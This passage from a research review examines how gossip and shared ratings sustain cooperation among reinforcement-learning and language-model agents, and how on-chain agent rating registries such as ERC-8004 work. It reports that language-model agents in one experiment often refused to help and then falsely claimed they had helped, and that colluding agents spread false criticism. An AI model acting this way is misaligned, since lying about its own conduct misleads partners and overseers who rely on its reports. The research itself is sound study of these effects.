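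A market of purchasing agents involves both kinds of decision. A purchaser that stops hiring a careless contractor is choosing a partner, and it probably doesn't have to justify the choice to anyone. But if a contractor accepts a job and then works less carefully because the purchaser has a bad rating, other agents may see only the poor work. The contractor's reputation then depends on whether those agents share its low opinion of the purchaser.

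## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

In the models discussed so far, agents keep a fixed strategy until they copy a more successful agent. Many AI agents instead develop their behaviour through reinforcement learning, trying different actions and repeating those that bring a high reward. Four recent experiments let such agents rate one another. They differ in how ratings spread and in what the agents are rewarded for, and the rewards matter more.

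### Changing how far ratings travel

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva give each agent an opinion of every other agent, on a scale from −1 to 1. When an agent sees another behave well or badly, it moves its opinion towards 1 or −1. It then replaces that opinion with the average of those held by all agents within a certain distance, the broadcast radius. Opinions stay private if the radius is zero, and all agents hold the same opinions after each step if it is unlimited. An agent's reputation is the average opinion of it over recent steps, and its reward is what it earns in the game plus its reputation. Wu and Silva ran each setting ten times.

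One of their two games is a prisoner's dilemma for 15 agents, split at random into groups of five in every round. Each agent must choose to cooperate with all four others in its group or with none. The payoffs are those of a donation game with a b/c of 2, plus a fixed payment of 1. All agents approve of cooperation, but only those that cooperated themselves disapprove of defection. Agents with reputations learned to cooperate in about 95 per cent of rounds, while agents without reputations always defected.

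Wu and Silva write that cooperation reached this level "across all broadcast radii", but they report results for this game only for radii of 5, 10 and unlimited. The prisoner's dilemma runs show that adding reputation leads to cooperation, but not whether gossip contributes, because Wu and Silva tested private opinions only in the other game. The number of agents within a radius of 5 or 10 is also unclear, because the players have no positions and the paper doesn't define distance for this game.

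They attribute the similar results to agents seeing enough for themselves that gossip could add little. Each agent watches four of the 14 others per round, so after ten rounds of a 1,000-round episode it has seen about 97 per cent of them at least once.

In the model behind τ*, by contrast, agents that observe more often need more gossip, because each new observation replaces the old rating. The agents in *Gossip Agents* add each observation to a moving average. They also see every act correctly and ignore the recipient's reputation when they judge an act. Once nearly all agents cooperate, all observers approach the same ratings without gossiping. Wu and Silva's explanation is therefore plausible, although only runs with private opinions could confirm it.

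In the other game, Harvest, ten agents collect apples on a map and can see only five tiles in each direction. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and not at all where none are left. Agents can fire a beam that removes another agent from play for a while. They disapprove of any agent that takes one of the last two apples in view or fires at an agent in good standing.

Without reputations, the average return per agent fell to about 50 apples as the agents learned to strip the map. With reputations, it rose above 110 at all three sharing radii tested (zero, 5 and unlimited). Wider sharing increased the return further and made harvesting more sustainable, meaning agents collected their apples later in the episode on average. Sustainability also varied less between runs with wider sharing. Gossip probably helped more here because agents see only part of the map.

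However, equality was lower with unlimited sharing than with private opinions, which left it about the same as without reputations. Wu and Silva suggest that when everybody knows which agents have a bad reputation, everybody fires at them, and they get little chance to recover. In line with this, the beam hit agents in bad standing most consistently when sharing was unlimited. A radius of 5 kept most of the gain in sustainability without the loss of equality.

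### When reputation is part of the reward

In the evolutionary model, a good reputation benefits an agent only through the help it brings. Agents in *Gossip Agents* receive a direct reward for their reputation, which removes much of the incentive problem that the evolutionary model studies.

If everybody else in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates, an agent that always cooperates earns 2 per round and has a reputation close to 1, for a total reward of 3. An agent that always defects earns 3 but has a reputation close to −1, for a total of 2. Cooperation is therefore the better choice even if nobody ever treats a defector differently. If everybody else defects, both choices give a total of 1, because a lone cooperator earns nothing but has a reputation of 1, while another defector earns 1 and has a reputation of 0. In the evolutionary model, by contrast, a lone discriminator always does worse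 than the refusers around it.

The reward also weakens the comparison between radii, because Wu and Silva calculate the reputation used in the reward from the whole population's opinions, whatever the radius. Even when agents in Harvest keep their opinions private, each agent's reward depends on what all the others think of it.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such a reward contributes. They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each plays the prisoner's dilemma with the same four neighbours. Every agent learns both when to cooperate and how to rate its neighbours. Its reputation, from 0 to 1, is a running average of the ratings its neighbours give it. In their method, LR2, an agent keeps a fixed share of its payoff, and the rest is multiplied by its reputation. The payoffs below are equivalent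 to donation games with the b/c shown.

| b/c | No reputations | Agents only see reputations | Reputation also affects reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% cooperate | 95% | 100% |
| 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 11, seeing reputations is almost enough for cooperation. At a ratio of 4.3, agents that only see reputations don't cooperate at all. The formula for τ* gives a low gossip requirement at that ratio, about 0.14, but it describes whether cooperation lasts once it is common. These agents started with random choices and had to learn both what a rating means and how to respond to it.

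Cooperation also depends on how much of the payoff is tied to reputation. In a slightly harder version of the game, cooperation was 98 per cent when half of the payoff depended on reputation, 82 per cent when 40 per cent did, and 15 per cent when 30 per cent did. A rough calculation explains the drop. Among cooperators, a defector earns 1.3 from each neighbour and a cooperator earns 1. If the defector's reputation is 0 and the cooperator's is 1, the cooperator keeps its full payoff, while the defector keeps 0.65 when half of the payoff depends on reputation and 0.91 when 30 per cent does. The advantage of cooperating therefore shrinks from 0.35 to 0.09. In practice, cooperators have less than perfect reputations, which reduces the advantage further.

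The published code may reward reputation even more strongly. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, report that the code by default adds four times an agent's reputation to its payoff. Defecting against four cooperating neighbours gains an agent only 1.2, so a reputation bonus of up to 4 could outweigh that gain.

An operator can train its own agents to value reputation but can't make other operators do the same. Ren and colleagues tested the effect of this by adding agents that care only about their payoffs. When these agents made up 10 per cent of the population, cooperation fell from 82 to 35 per cent, and at 30 per cent it disappeared. In a market where each firm trains its agents for profit, most agents might care only about their payoffs.

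Rewarding reputation also changes which norms sustain cooperation. Ren and colleagues replaced the learned ratings with fixed norms in the same game. Cooperation reached 80 per cent under image scoring, 52 per cent under Simple Standing, 3 per cent under Shunning and zero under Stern Judging. In the evolutionary theory, however, image scoring is the norm that fails. The results probably differ because every act of cooperation earns a good reputation under image scoring, so rewarding reputation also rewards cooperation. Under Stern Judging, agents also earn a good reputation by refusing to help bad partners, so those surrounded by defectors can defect and stay in good standing.

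### Learning from payoffs alone

Agents that learn only from their payoffs face the same incentive problem as those in the evolutionary model. Lin and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, learning agents with public reputations began to cooperate only after the experimenters added an extra reward or agents with fixed strategies.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, leave the reward unchanged. In their method, COOPER, each agent learns to combine its neighbours' ratings with its own, revise a rating after a game, and act on the ratings. Ten agents share ratings along a fixed network but play donation games with random partners. In the main experiments, b/c is about 1.7 and results are averaged over six runs. On a network with a few well-connected hubs, the agents learned to cooperate 73 per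 cent of the time.

Cooperation dropped considerably when Song and colleagues switched gossip off. It never developed when they instead prevented agents from revising ratings after their own games. All ratings start at zero, so without these revisions agents had no information about conduct to spread through gossip. Cooperation also fell to 47 per cent when agents could misreport their ratings.

The agents may not have learned indirect reciprocity. On a fully connected network, they tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with, and to cooperate after defecting. Song and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that both cooperate in one round and both defect in the next. They argue that neither agent can gain by deviating, but they consider only a single deviation. Under the rules in their example, an agent's rating of its partner depends on the agent's own last action,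 so the agent keeps alternating whatever its partner does. A partner that always defects would then earn 0.5 every other round, or 0.25 on average, compared with 0.1 for one that also alternates. A high rate of cooperation therefore doesn't prove that agents have learned to defect against partners who deserve it.

Lin and colleagues study a simpler case, in which one agent learns and all the others have fixed strategies. Every rating goes on a public record. An act changes the learner's rating, which affects how a third agent treats it much later, and this later treatment is hard for ordinary learning methods to link to the act. Their learner therefore models how the others act and rate, and uses these models to calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would eventually affect its payoff.

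In the main test, the learner met one agent that never helps and one that helps more when its own and its partner's reputations are good. It earned 99 per cent of the reference payoff for full cooperation. Learners using standard methods earned 69 to 80 per cent and treated everybody alike. An agent can thus learn to discriminate from payoffs alone, at least when everybody else has a settled strategy and sees the same ratings.

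When no agent helped the same partner twice in an episode, the learner's payoff fell to about 80 per cent of the reference. In six of seven runs, it still used reputations to decide whom to help, but in all seven, its ratings of others no longer depended on what they had done. Lin and colleagues found that the learning signal for its ratings had shrunk to a fifth of its former strength. In larger populations, each rating also has less influence because each reputation combines many of them.

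In markets where agents rarely meet again, they rely most on shared ratings but have the least to gain from giving informative ones. The formula for τ* doesn't account for this because it assumes that agents pass on their ratings truthfully and lose nothing by doing so.

### Which experiments vary the amount of information

Only *Gossip Agents* varies how far ratings travel while keeping the rest of the game the same, and it does so at just three radii per game. For the most part, the other experiments compare agents that have some kind of information with agents that don't. Ren and colleagues switch the visibility of reputations and their role in the reward, and Song and colleagues switch gossip. Lin and colleagues keep the record public throughout, so agreement about ratings is always complete. All three also include comparisons in which the amount of information changes by degrees, but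 other things change with it:

| Experiment | What varied | Result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Neighbours on a grid: 3, 4 or 8 | 97%, 82% or 1% cooperate | Number of partners |
| Ren and colleagues | Random opponents per round: 1, 4 or 8 | 99%, 99% or 0% cooperate | Number of partners |
| Song and colleagues | Population: 10, 30 or 60 | 73%, 40% or 34% cooperate | Training with each partner |
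| Lin and colleagues | Past ratings that others remember: 1, 3 or all | Payoff of 4.36, 4.29 or 4.26 out of 4.5 | Speed at which reputations change |

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, an agent with more neighbours receives ratings from more sources but must also learn a single action that suits more partners. The collapse at eight neighbours therefore doesn't mean that additional ratings are harmful.

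Song and colleagues suspect that cooperation declines in larger populations because gossip has further to travel, which would fit the theory that large populations need more gossip. A rating takes an average of about 1.6 steps to get from one agent to another in a population of 10, and about 3 in a population of 60. Among networks of 10 agents, however, cooperation was lowest where everybody was linked and every rating arrived in a single step. Agents in larger populations also had more partners but the same number of training steps, so each pair met about 500 times in a population of 60, compared with about 3,300 times in a population of 10. Changing the starting ratings had an effect similar in size to that of changing the population size. Cooperation among 10 agents dropped from 73 to 38 per cent when they all began with the best possible rating instead of a neutral one.

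A shorter memory was slightly better for Lin and colleagues' learner because other agents noticed its good behaviour sooner. Those agents helped in proportion to reputation, and the learner's best strategy was to help everybody. The result therefore provides little evidence about how much history agents need to tell good partners from bad ones.

Ren and colleagues also varied the pressure to agree by penalising agents whose ratings differed from those of others. Cooperation was highest when this penalty had a fifth of the weight of the agents' own payoffs. Under the strongest temptation to defect, cooperation was lowest when the penalty and payoffs had equal weight. Some pressure to agree seems to help agents settle on a common standard, but too much may lead them to copy one another's ratings instead of judging conduct.

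A cleaner test would vary only the chance q that an agent sees its partner's reputation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes a donation game for learning agents with this parameter. Agents treat a partner as good if they can't see its reputation, so a bad rating has consequences only when others can see it. Among discriminators, an agent should therefore gain from helping only if qb exceeds c. Kim and Murase derived the same condition for missing ratings.

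## Experiments with language-model agents

Reinforcement-learning agents have to learn by trial and error what a rating means. Language models have already learned from their training data what praise and blame usually imply, so they can use gossip from the first round. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this prior learning may explain part of the cooperation in their experiments.

### Gossip that reaches everybody

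In the ALIGN system, nine agents that run the same model play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Each of the 36 pairs meets once, so nobody can repay a partner directly, and every agent acts four times as donor and four times as recipient. Only the recipient sees what the donor does. The recipient then picks one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and writes a message about the donor in a log that all agents read. The prompt tells agents to maximise their own long-term payoff and doesn't ask them to cooperate.

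Whether helping pays depends on the discount factor, γ, which is the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Suppose that donors refuse to help anyone with a reported refusal in the log. An agent that keeps helping alternates between paying c and receiving b, which is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

An agent that refuses to help gets nothing now and nothing later, so helping is at least as good as refusing if γ ≥ c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. This resembles the condition for missing ratings, qb > c, except that delay rather than ignorance reduces the value of future help.

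In the proof by Zhu and colleagues, recipients report only whether the donor helped. This brings back the weakness of image scoring, because a donor that refuses a known refuser gets a bad report itself. In ALIGN, the only witness to a deserved refusal is the agent that deserved it. Free text leaves room for context, and readers can check what the log contains about the witness. Recipients in the proof also have no positive reason to be truthful, since their messages don't affect how others treat them.

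Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs per setting and γ at 0.99. They class the first four models in the table as reasoning models and the other four as chat models. The table gives the percentage of games in which donors helped.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | 0/1 signals, no agreed meaning | 0/1 signals, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
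| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 20 | 99 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 | 3 | 56 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 | 19 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 | 87 | 100 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 10 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 26 | 47 |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model, but the results for Gemini and Qwen varied widely between runs, with standard errors above 20 percentage points. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

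The third column of results covers agents that know which round is the last. A donor in the last round has no future help to lose, so it should refuse. A donor in the round before then has nothing to lose either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The reasoning models almost always refused. Both versions of the game actually end after 36 games, but they differ in whether the prompt announces the end or describes the game as continuing indefinitely. An operator that tells its agents when it will retire them could therefore undermine cooperation, even if gossip spreads well.

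GPT-4o mini cooperated nearly as often in games with a known end as in games without one, and it helped in 36 per cent of games even when nobody could gossip. High cooperation in this model is therefore weak evidence that gossip gives agents a reason to help. The models also differed in how they responded to the discount factor. When Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner helped in 80 per cent of games and o4-mini in 97 per cent. At 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, cooperation fell to zero in DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and to 1 per cent in o4-mini, but GPT-4o mini always helped.

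A simulated market gave similar results. Six sellers choose whether to make high-quality products or low-quality ones, which cost less to produce, and six buyers choose whether to buy a standard product, a more expensive customised one or nothing. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, public reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 per cent. With o4-mini, sellers already chose high quality 82 per cent of the time without reviews. Reviews hardly changed this, but they raised the share of customised purchases from 27 to 72 per cent, so their main effect was probably to make buyers more trusting.

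### Liars and signals without an agreed meaning

Zhu and colleagues also added two colluding agents that never help, praise each other and falsely criticise everybody else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The evolutionary theory defines stability by the same comparison of payoffs. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to agents checking public messages against their own experience. However, an attacker with many false identities might be harder to outnumber than two colluders.

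Conflicting reports were a bigger problem in another test, where donors could publish their own account of what they had done. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still always cooperated and always reported truthfully, but cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent in LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 73 to 22 per cent in Kimi and from 69 per cent to zero in Qwen. Agents running these three models often refused to help and then claimed to have helped. This second source of information reduced cooperation because some donors expected to get away with lying.

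In the last two columns of the table, recipients can send only a 0 or a 1. Without an agreed meaning for the two signals, average cooperation across the eight models drops from 86 to 43 per cent. Donors running o4-mini reasoned that a signal nobody could interpret would not bring them help later. Once the prompt explains that 1 means approval and 0 means a warning, the average recovers to 77 per cent.

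Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals cannot fully replace free text. Four models cooperated less with binary signals whose meaning was agreed than with free text, but none of these differences is much larger than its standard error. The evidence that agents need a shared meaning for the signals is much stronger. An operator can supply that meaning in a single sentence, and binary signals are easier to pass on without error.

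### Why ALIGN does not locate a minimum

Every message in ALIGN reaches every agent, which corresponds to unlimited gossip or to a single source that everybody always consults. ALIGN's condition without gossip provides less information than a gossip duration (τ) of zero in the evolutionary model, where each agent still observes how every other agent treats someone. Without gossip in ALIGN, agents see only how their own past partners treated them, and they never meet those partners again.

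The two conditions therefore differ both in whether agents know anything about strangers and in whether they share what they know. The jump from 0 to 100 per cent cooperation doesn't show how much of the log agents need. Sending each message to two, four or six of the other agents would have given intermediate points. The results also don't show how far agents agreed, because agents can draw different conclusions from the same log and the experiments didn't collect their ratings.

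Cooperation also depends on how a model processes the log. Zhu and colleagues removed a step in which agents reflect on what has happened so far, but left the gossip unchanged. Cooperation fell to zero in Kimi and Qwen, but rose from 60 to 98 per cent in Gemini. The minimum amount of shared reputation information estimated for one model and prompt may therefore not apply to another.

### Gossip to one listener at a time

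In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) give agents much less shared information. In their RepuNet system, an agent describes each partner in words and scores the partner from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to gossip about the encounter and, if so, picks one listener. The listener judges how credible the report is, partly from the speaker's reputation, and updates its own score for the partner. If all 20 agents play once per round, each agent hears on average at most one report per round, and that report concerns only one of the 19 other agents.

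Agents can also choose whom to stay connected to, which lets them avoid partners that treated them badly. Ren, Fu and colleagues tested the system on a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game, running each five times with GPT-4o mini. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices over the last five rounds.

| What agents can do | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
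|---|---|---|---|
| Form reputations and gossip | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Form reputations only | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip only | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Gossip adds only 2 to 4 percentage points if agents already keep reputations from their own encounters. One reason may be that agents can meet the same partner again, which makes direct experience useful. Another is that about 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, so agents seldom learned about free-riders from it. The prompts in the prisoner's dilemma also describe half of the agents as altruistic and cooperative, so reputations build on an existing tendency to cooperate.

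Ren, Fu and colleagues show that language-model agents can sustain cooperation with little gossip when they can choose partners. In Giardini and Vilone's simulations, by contrast, partner choice failed without gossip, but those agents played only a few rounds and could not change their strategy in response to their reputations. Neither study tests whether agents agree enough to judge a refusal in the same way.

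### Short histories instead of gossip

In an earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), donors see an accurate record of past giving instead of other agents' opinions. Twelve agents play a donation game in which the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. Each donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. No two agents meet twice. After 12 rounds, the richer half survive, and new agents receive the survivors' strategies as advice.

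Over ten generations, donations grew in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not reliably in those of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record from three steps to one, cooperation developed less strongly with Claude and disappeared with Gemini. This comparison changes the kind of information as well as the amount. With one step, a donor knows that the recipient was stingy to somebody, but not whether that person had been stingy earlier, which rules out norms such as Stern Judging.

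Even Claude agents failed to establish cooperation in two of five runs. In those runs, first-generation agents gave away 44 and 47 per cent of their resources on average, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation requires a threshold level of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to locate any threshold. The evolutionary theory also predicts that the starting mix matters.

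### Do models judge the same act alike?

To predict whether gossip is necessary, a designer would have to know how often two agents reach the same verdict on their own. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate donors as good or bad in 43,200 short scenarios. Each scenario stated the donor's action and the model's existing opinion of the recipient.

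Nearly all models approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients. Some of these models condemned refusing to help bad recipients, as image scoring does, while others accepted it, as Simple Standing does. Newer and larger versions tended towards Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging, while Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards Shunning.

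These differences matter whenever discriminators refuse to help. Suppose that 10 per cent of recipients are in bad standing and that everybody agrees who they are. When a discriminator refuses to help one of them, a model that follows image scoring lowers the discriminator's reputation, while one that follows Simple Standing doesn't. The two models therefore disagree about one act in ten even if neither makes a mistake. Models that follow Simple Standing and Stern Judging would agree about all of these refusals.

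Individual models were not always consistent either. Their verdicts changed with the names of the people involved, and more strongly with the context, particularly in Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Two agents running the same model could therefore disagree about similar conduct if they saw it in different settings.

Pires and colleagues put the measured norms into an evolutionary model that uses Kawakatsu and colleagues' formula for gossip. Llama 3.3 70B produced the most cooperation of the language models they compared when ratings were public, but almost none when ratings were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose norm is close to image scoring, produced a moderate amount in both cases. The calculation assumes the whole population consults one language model, so it doesn't show what happens when members consult different ones.

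Prompts can change the norm. When Pires and colleagues told models that their ratings should maximise cooperation, every model tested moved towards image scoring. An operator who wants a particular norm should probably state the rule, not just the goal.

### A shared model can share its mistakes

Agents that run the same model and receive the same evidence will often agree without gossip. But if Alice and Charlie run the same model and have seen different acts by Bob, they may still disagree about him and about anyone who refuses to cooperate with him. To remove this disagreement, they would also have to share their records or ratings.

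Agreement that comes from a common model can also be wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

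k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With nine judges, this comes to 2.2. The majority was right 72 per cent of the time, about as often as the best single model. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 per cent of cases.

Such correlations weaken the case for collecting several verdicts on each agent. If nine signed verdicts are each correct 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is almost always right. But if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.39, the majority is wrong about 7 per cent of the time under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated votes. That is not much better than the 10 per cent error rate of a single verdict. Everyone who adopts the majority view would still agree, so the problem would not show up in h_G,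 the conditional agreement.

Other tests have found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, compared with 91 per cent for the best model alone. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), three Claude models and GPT-4.1 all failed the same six of 46 difficult science questions, though that sample is too small to measure the overlap precisely.

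Better models may not solve this, because more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Models from different companies can also make the same errors. One from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

None of these tests involves rating a trading partner, so the correlation in a market could be higher or lower. But shared mistakes would be particularly harmful in a market because agents can exploit them. A careless contractor would usually be caught if inspectors independently missed a fifth of careless work, but if they all missed the same fifth, the contractor could learn which kind of carelessness passes and get away with it every time. A designer could test for this by planting many kinds of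 poor work and checking whether the same items fool every model.

### Relaying ratings

Models can also change a rating when they pass it on. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested chains in which models repeatedly translate or rewrite a text. The information became more distorted as chains grew longer, and using more languages or models often increased the distortion. Stricter prompts and a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random, reduced it but did not eliminate it.

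These results don't give the probability that a good rating turns into a bad one, which the gossip model needs. A text can lose many details and still convey a clear verdict, although losing a single "not" can reverse it. Some gossip is also unclear from the start. In a prisoner's dilemma version of ALIGN, only 43 per cent of reasoning models' messages about a defection and 38 per cent of chat models' were negative in tone. Many of the neutral messages probably still stated what had happened, but a reader that relied on tone would miss more than half of the defections.

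*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a relay experiment that passes 20 texts along chains of 15 agents, with five runs per text and three sets of instructions, and measures how similar each version is to the original. A designer could adapt this to ratings by starting each chain with a review that clearly implies a good or bad rating, then using a fixed test to record the implied rating after every step. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of flipping the rating, 87 per cent of ratings would still be correct after 15 steps.

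Each set of instructions involves 1,500 relays. If none flipped a rating, the flip rate would be below 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which is low enough for 100 agents at b/c = 5. With 10,000 agents, the rate would have to be below about one in 10,000, and showing this would take about 30,000 relays without a flip.

### Larger groups

In Kohli's results, five judges are equivalent to 2.0 independent votes and nine to 2.2. If the correlation between judges stayed the same, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. An agent that polls its peers therefore gains little accuracy from asking more than a few.

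This doesn't show how quickly a larger population reaches agreement, because Kohli's judges never see one another's votes. The donation games, dilemmas and markets described above have 5 to 20 interacting agents, and none of the experiments varies that number within the same game. So they can't show whether the number of reports each agent needs rises with the population as steeply as random copying implies.

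### An experiment to estimate τ*

An experiment could estimate the critical gossip duration, τ*, by varying how many peers each agent consults. A first version could use 50 agents with b = 5 and c = 1. Language models would judge the acts, and simple programs would make the donations according to each agent's current ratings, to exclude the effect of incentives.

1. Every agent plays every other. Each agent then picks one act by each other agent and asks its model for a good or bad rating under Stern Judging, given its own rating of the recipient.
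2. For each agent under discussion, every agent consults k random peers one after another and adopts each answer in turn. The value of k ranges from 0 to about 20 across runs.
3. After about 15 cycles, when ratings should have settled, the experimenter measures the average reputation, r, and h_G.
4. The experimenter replaces two agents with programs that never help, lets ratings settle again, and compares their earnings with those of the others.

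The estimate of τ* is the value of k/50 at which both types earn the same. If models misjudge 2 per cent of acts and donors fail to deliver help 2 per cent of the time, the formula predicts equal earnings at about six peers, with h_G at 0.61. The experimenter should measure the actual error rates with planted acts and adjust both predictions. A defector's income per turn varies by about 2.5 around its average, so estimating that average to within 0.2 takes at least 600 turns, which two defectors would complete in about seven cycles. A run of 40 cycles would require roughly 100,000 judgements, so it would be sensible to run a pilot with 25 agents and a quarter as many judgements per cycle.

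Running the experiment without consultation, once with agents that all use the same model and once with a mix of models, would show how much agreement comes from sharing a model. If h_G is clearly above r when k is 0, agents need less gossip than the formula predicts. The experimenter should also compare the ratings with the true record, since defectors could benefit from an error that all judges share.

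In a second version, the models would also decide whom to help and how to use their peers' answers. Their prompts should leave out how each partner treated them before, to rule out direct reciprocity. Agents that consult fewer peers should receive messages about parties outside the game instead, so that all prompts are equally long. The experiment should use models that refuse to help when there is no gossip, because a model that helps anyway would make cooperation look stable at any k.

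Repeating both versions with 25, 50 and 100 agents would show whether the formula describes how language models use gossip. If the agents copy opinions at random, the minimum number of peers should rise from about three to six and then twelve. It should stay nearly constant if they weigh several answers against one another, in which case the formula would greatly overestimate how much gossip a large market needs.

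## Observation: how deployed agents share ratings

An experimental estimate of τ* would apply to a real market only if the agents there rate one another, share the ratings and act on them. Outsiders can rarely check this because most dealings between agents are private. The best public data come from registries that use ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering and rating agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. These registries hold hundreds of thousands of ratings, but few agents have ratings from more than one party.

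### What the communication protocols leave out

Agents from different firms can already work with and pay one another. Anthropic's MCP connects agents to tools, Google's A2A lets agents describe their skills and hand over tasks, and x402 handles payments. But when De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed *ERC-8004*, they wrote that A2A operated within organisations and assumed that the agents trusted each other. Ethereum's later draft of *ERC-8004* adds that MCP doesn't inherently cover trust either. In a forum discussion of the proposal, one developer noted that the A2A documents mention agent registries without naming any, and said that different registries would probably have different reputation models.

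Newer proposals address other parts of the problem. The *ARD Specification*, an August 2026 draft written partly by Google and Hugging Face staff, describes search services that help agents find one another. The signals it lists for these services include usage patterns and the publisher's identity. A service that ranks agents by usage would send more work to those that are already popular, whether or not they treat their partners well. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, calls for standards that let agents prove a person authorised a transaction. Such proof shows who is responsible for an agent, but not how the agent treated earlier partners.

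### Who can write and read ERC-8004 ratings

The first ERC-8004 registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, followed within days. Each chain has an identity registry, which gives every agent a number, and a reputation registry, which stores ratings. The standard also includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found none operating on these chains by mid-May.

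In the later draft, a contractor that accepted a job was expected to sign a permission for the client to rate it from 0 to 100. The deployed version has neither the permission nor the scale. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that anyone with a wallet can rate any agent except its owner and approved operators. A contractor therefore can't block bad reviews by withholding permission, but reviewers that never dealt with it can also rate it. iMasters' tutorial *Introdução ao padrão ERC-8004* (2026) suggests that developers could restore the permission check by having contractors authorise each client automatically after a job.

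A rating is a number with up to two tags, such as "quality" or "speed", that show what the number measures. Clients may attach a longer report and proof of payment. They can revoke their ratings later, and anyone can add a response, for example to show that the contractor gave a refund.

Anyone can read the ratings. The registry has a function that returns the plain average of an agent's ratings, but the reader must supply a list of reviewers to include. There is no official score, so readers who trust different reviewers can get different averages for the same agent.

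Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on the three chains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Addresses that wrote ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no declared evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
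| Typical subjects | Trust, liveness, quality | Personality, knowledge | Trust, contract risk |

An agent can be registered without being in use. Only 3 per cent of registered agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that declared at least one service.

### One record, several scores

Readers that include the same reviewers can still compute different scores. Suppose Charlie has three ratings: 4 from a client using a five-point scale, 86 from a client using a hundred-point scale, and 1,640 from a client that reports his revenue in dollars. A reader that averages all three gets 577. One that discards numbers above 100 gets 45, and one that also converts the 4 to 80 gets 83. If each reader hires only contractors with scores of at least 70, only the first and third will hire Charlie.

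All three kinds of rating occur in practice. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found that ratings with the tag "review" had a median of 4, while a quarter of them were 86 or higher, which suggests that clients were using two scales. On Base, 764 ratings exceeded 100, and 730 of these were revenue figures. Filtering by tag would remove the revenue figures but wouldn't separate the two review scales.

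Several services turn the raw ratings into scores of their own. Quicknode's explorer keeps only ratings between 0 and 100 with approved tags, averages them for each tag, and gives less weight to reviewers whose wallets have little history. Helixa ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. Users of one service share the same scores but may disagree with users of another.

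### An escrow marketplace with separate records

The Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), a marketplace on Base, keeps a more reliable record of who worked for whom. Xiong and colleagues describe how a job proceeds:

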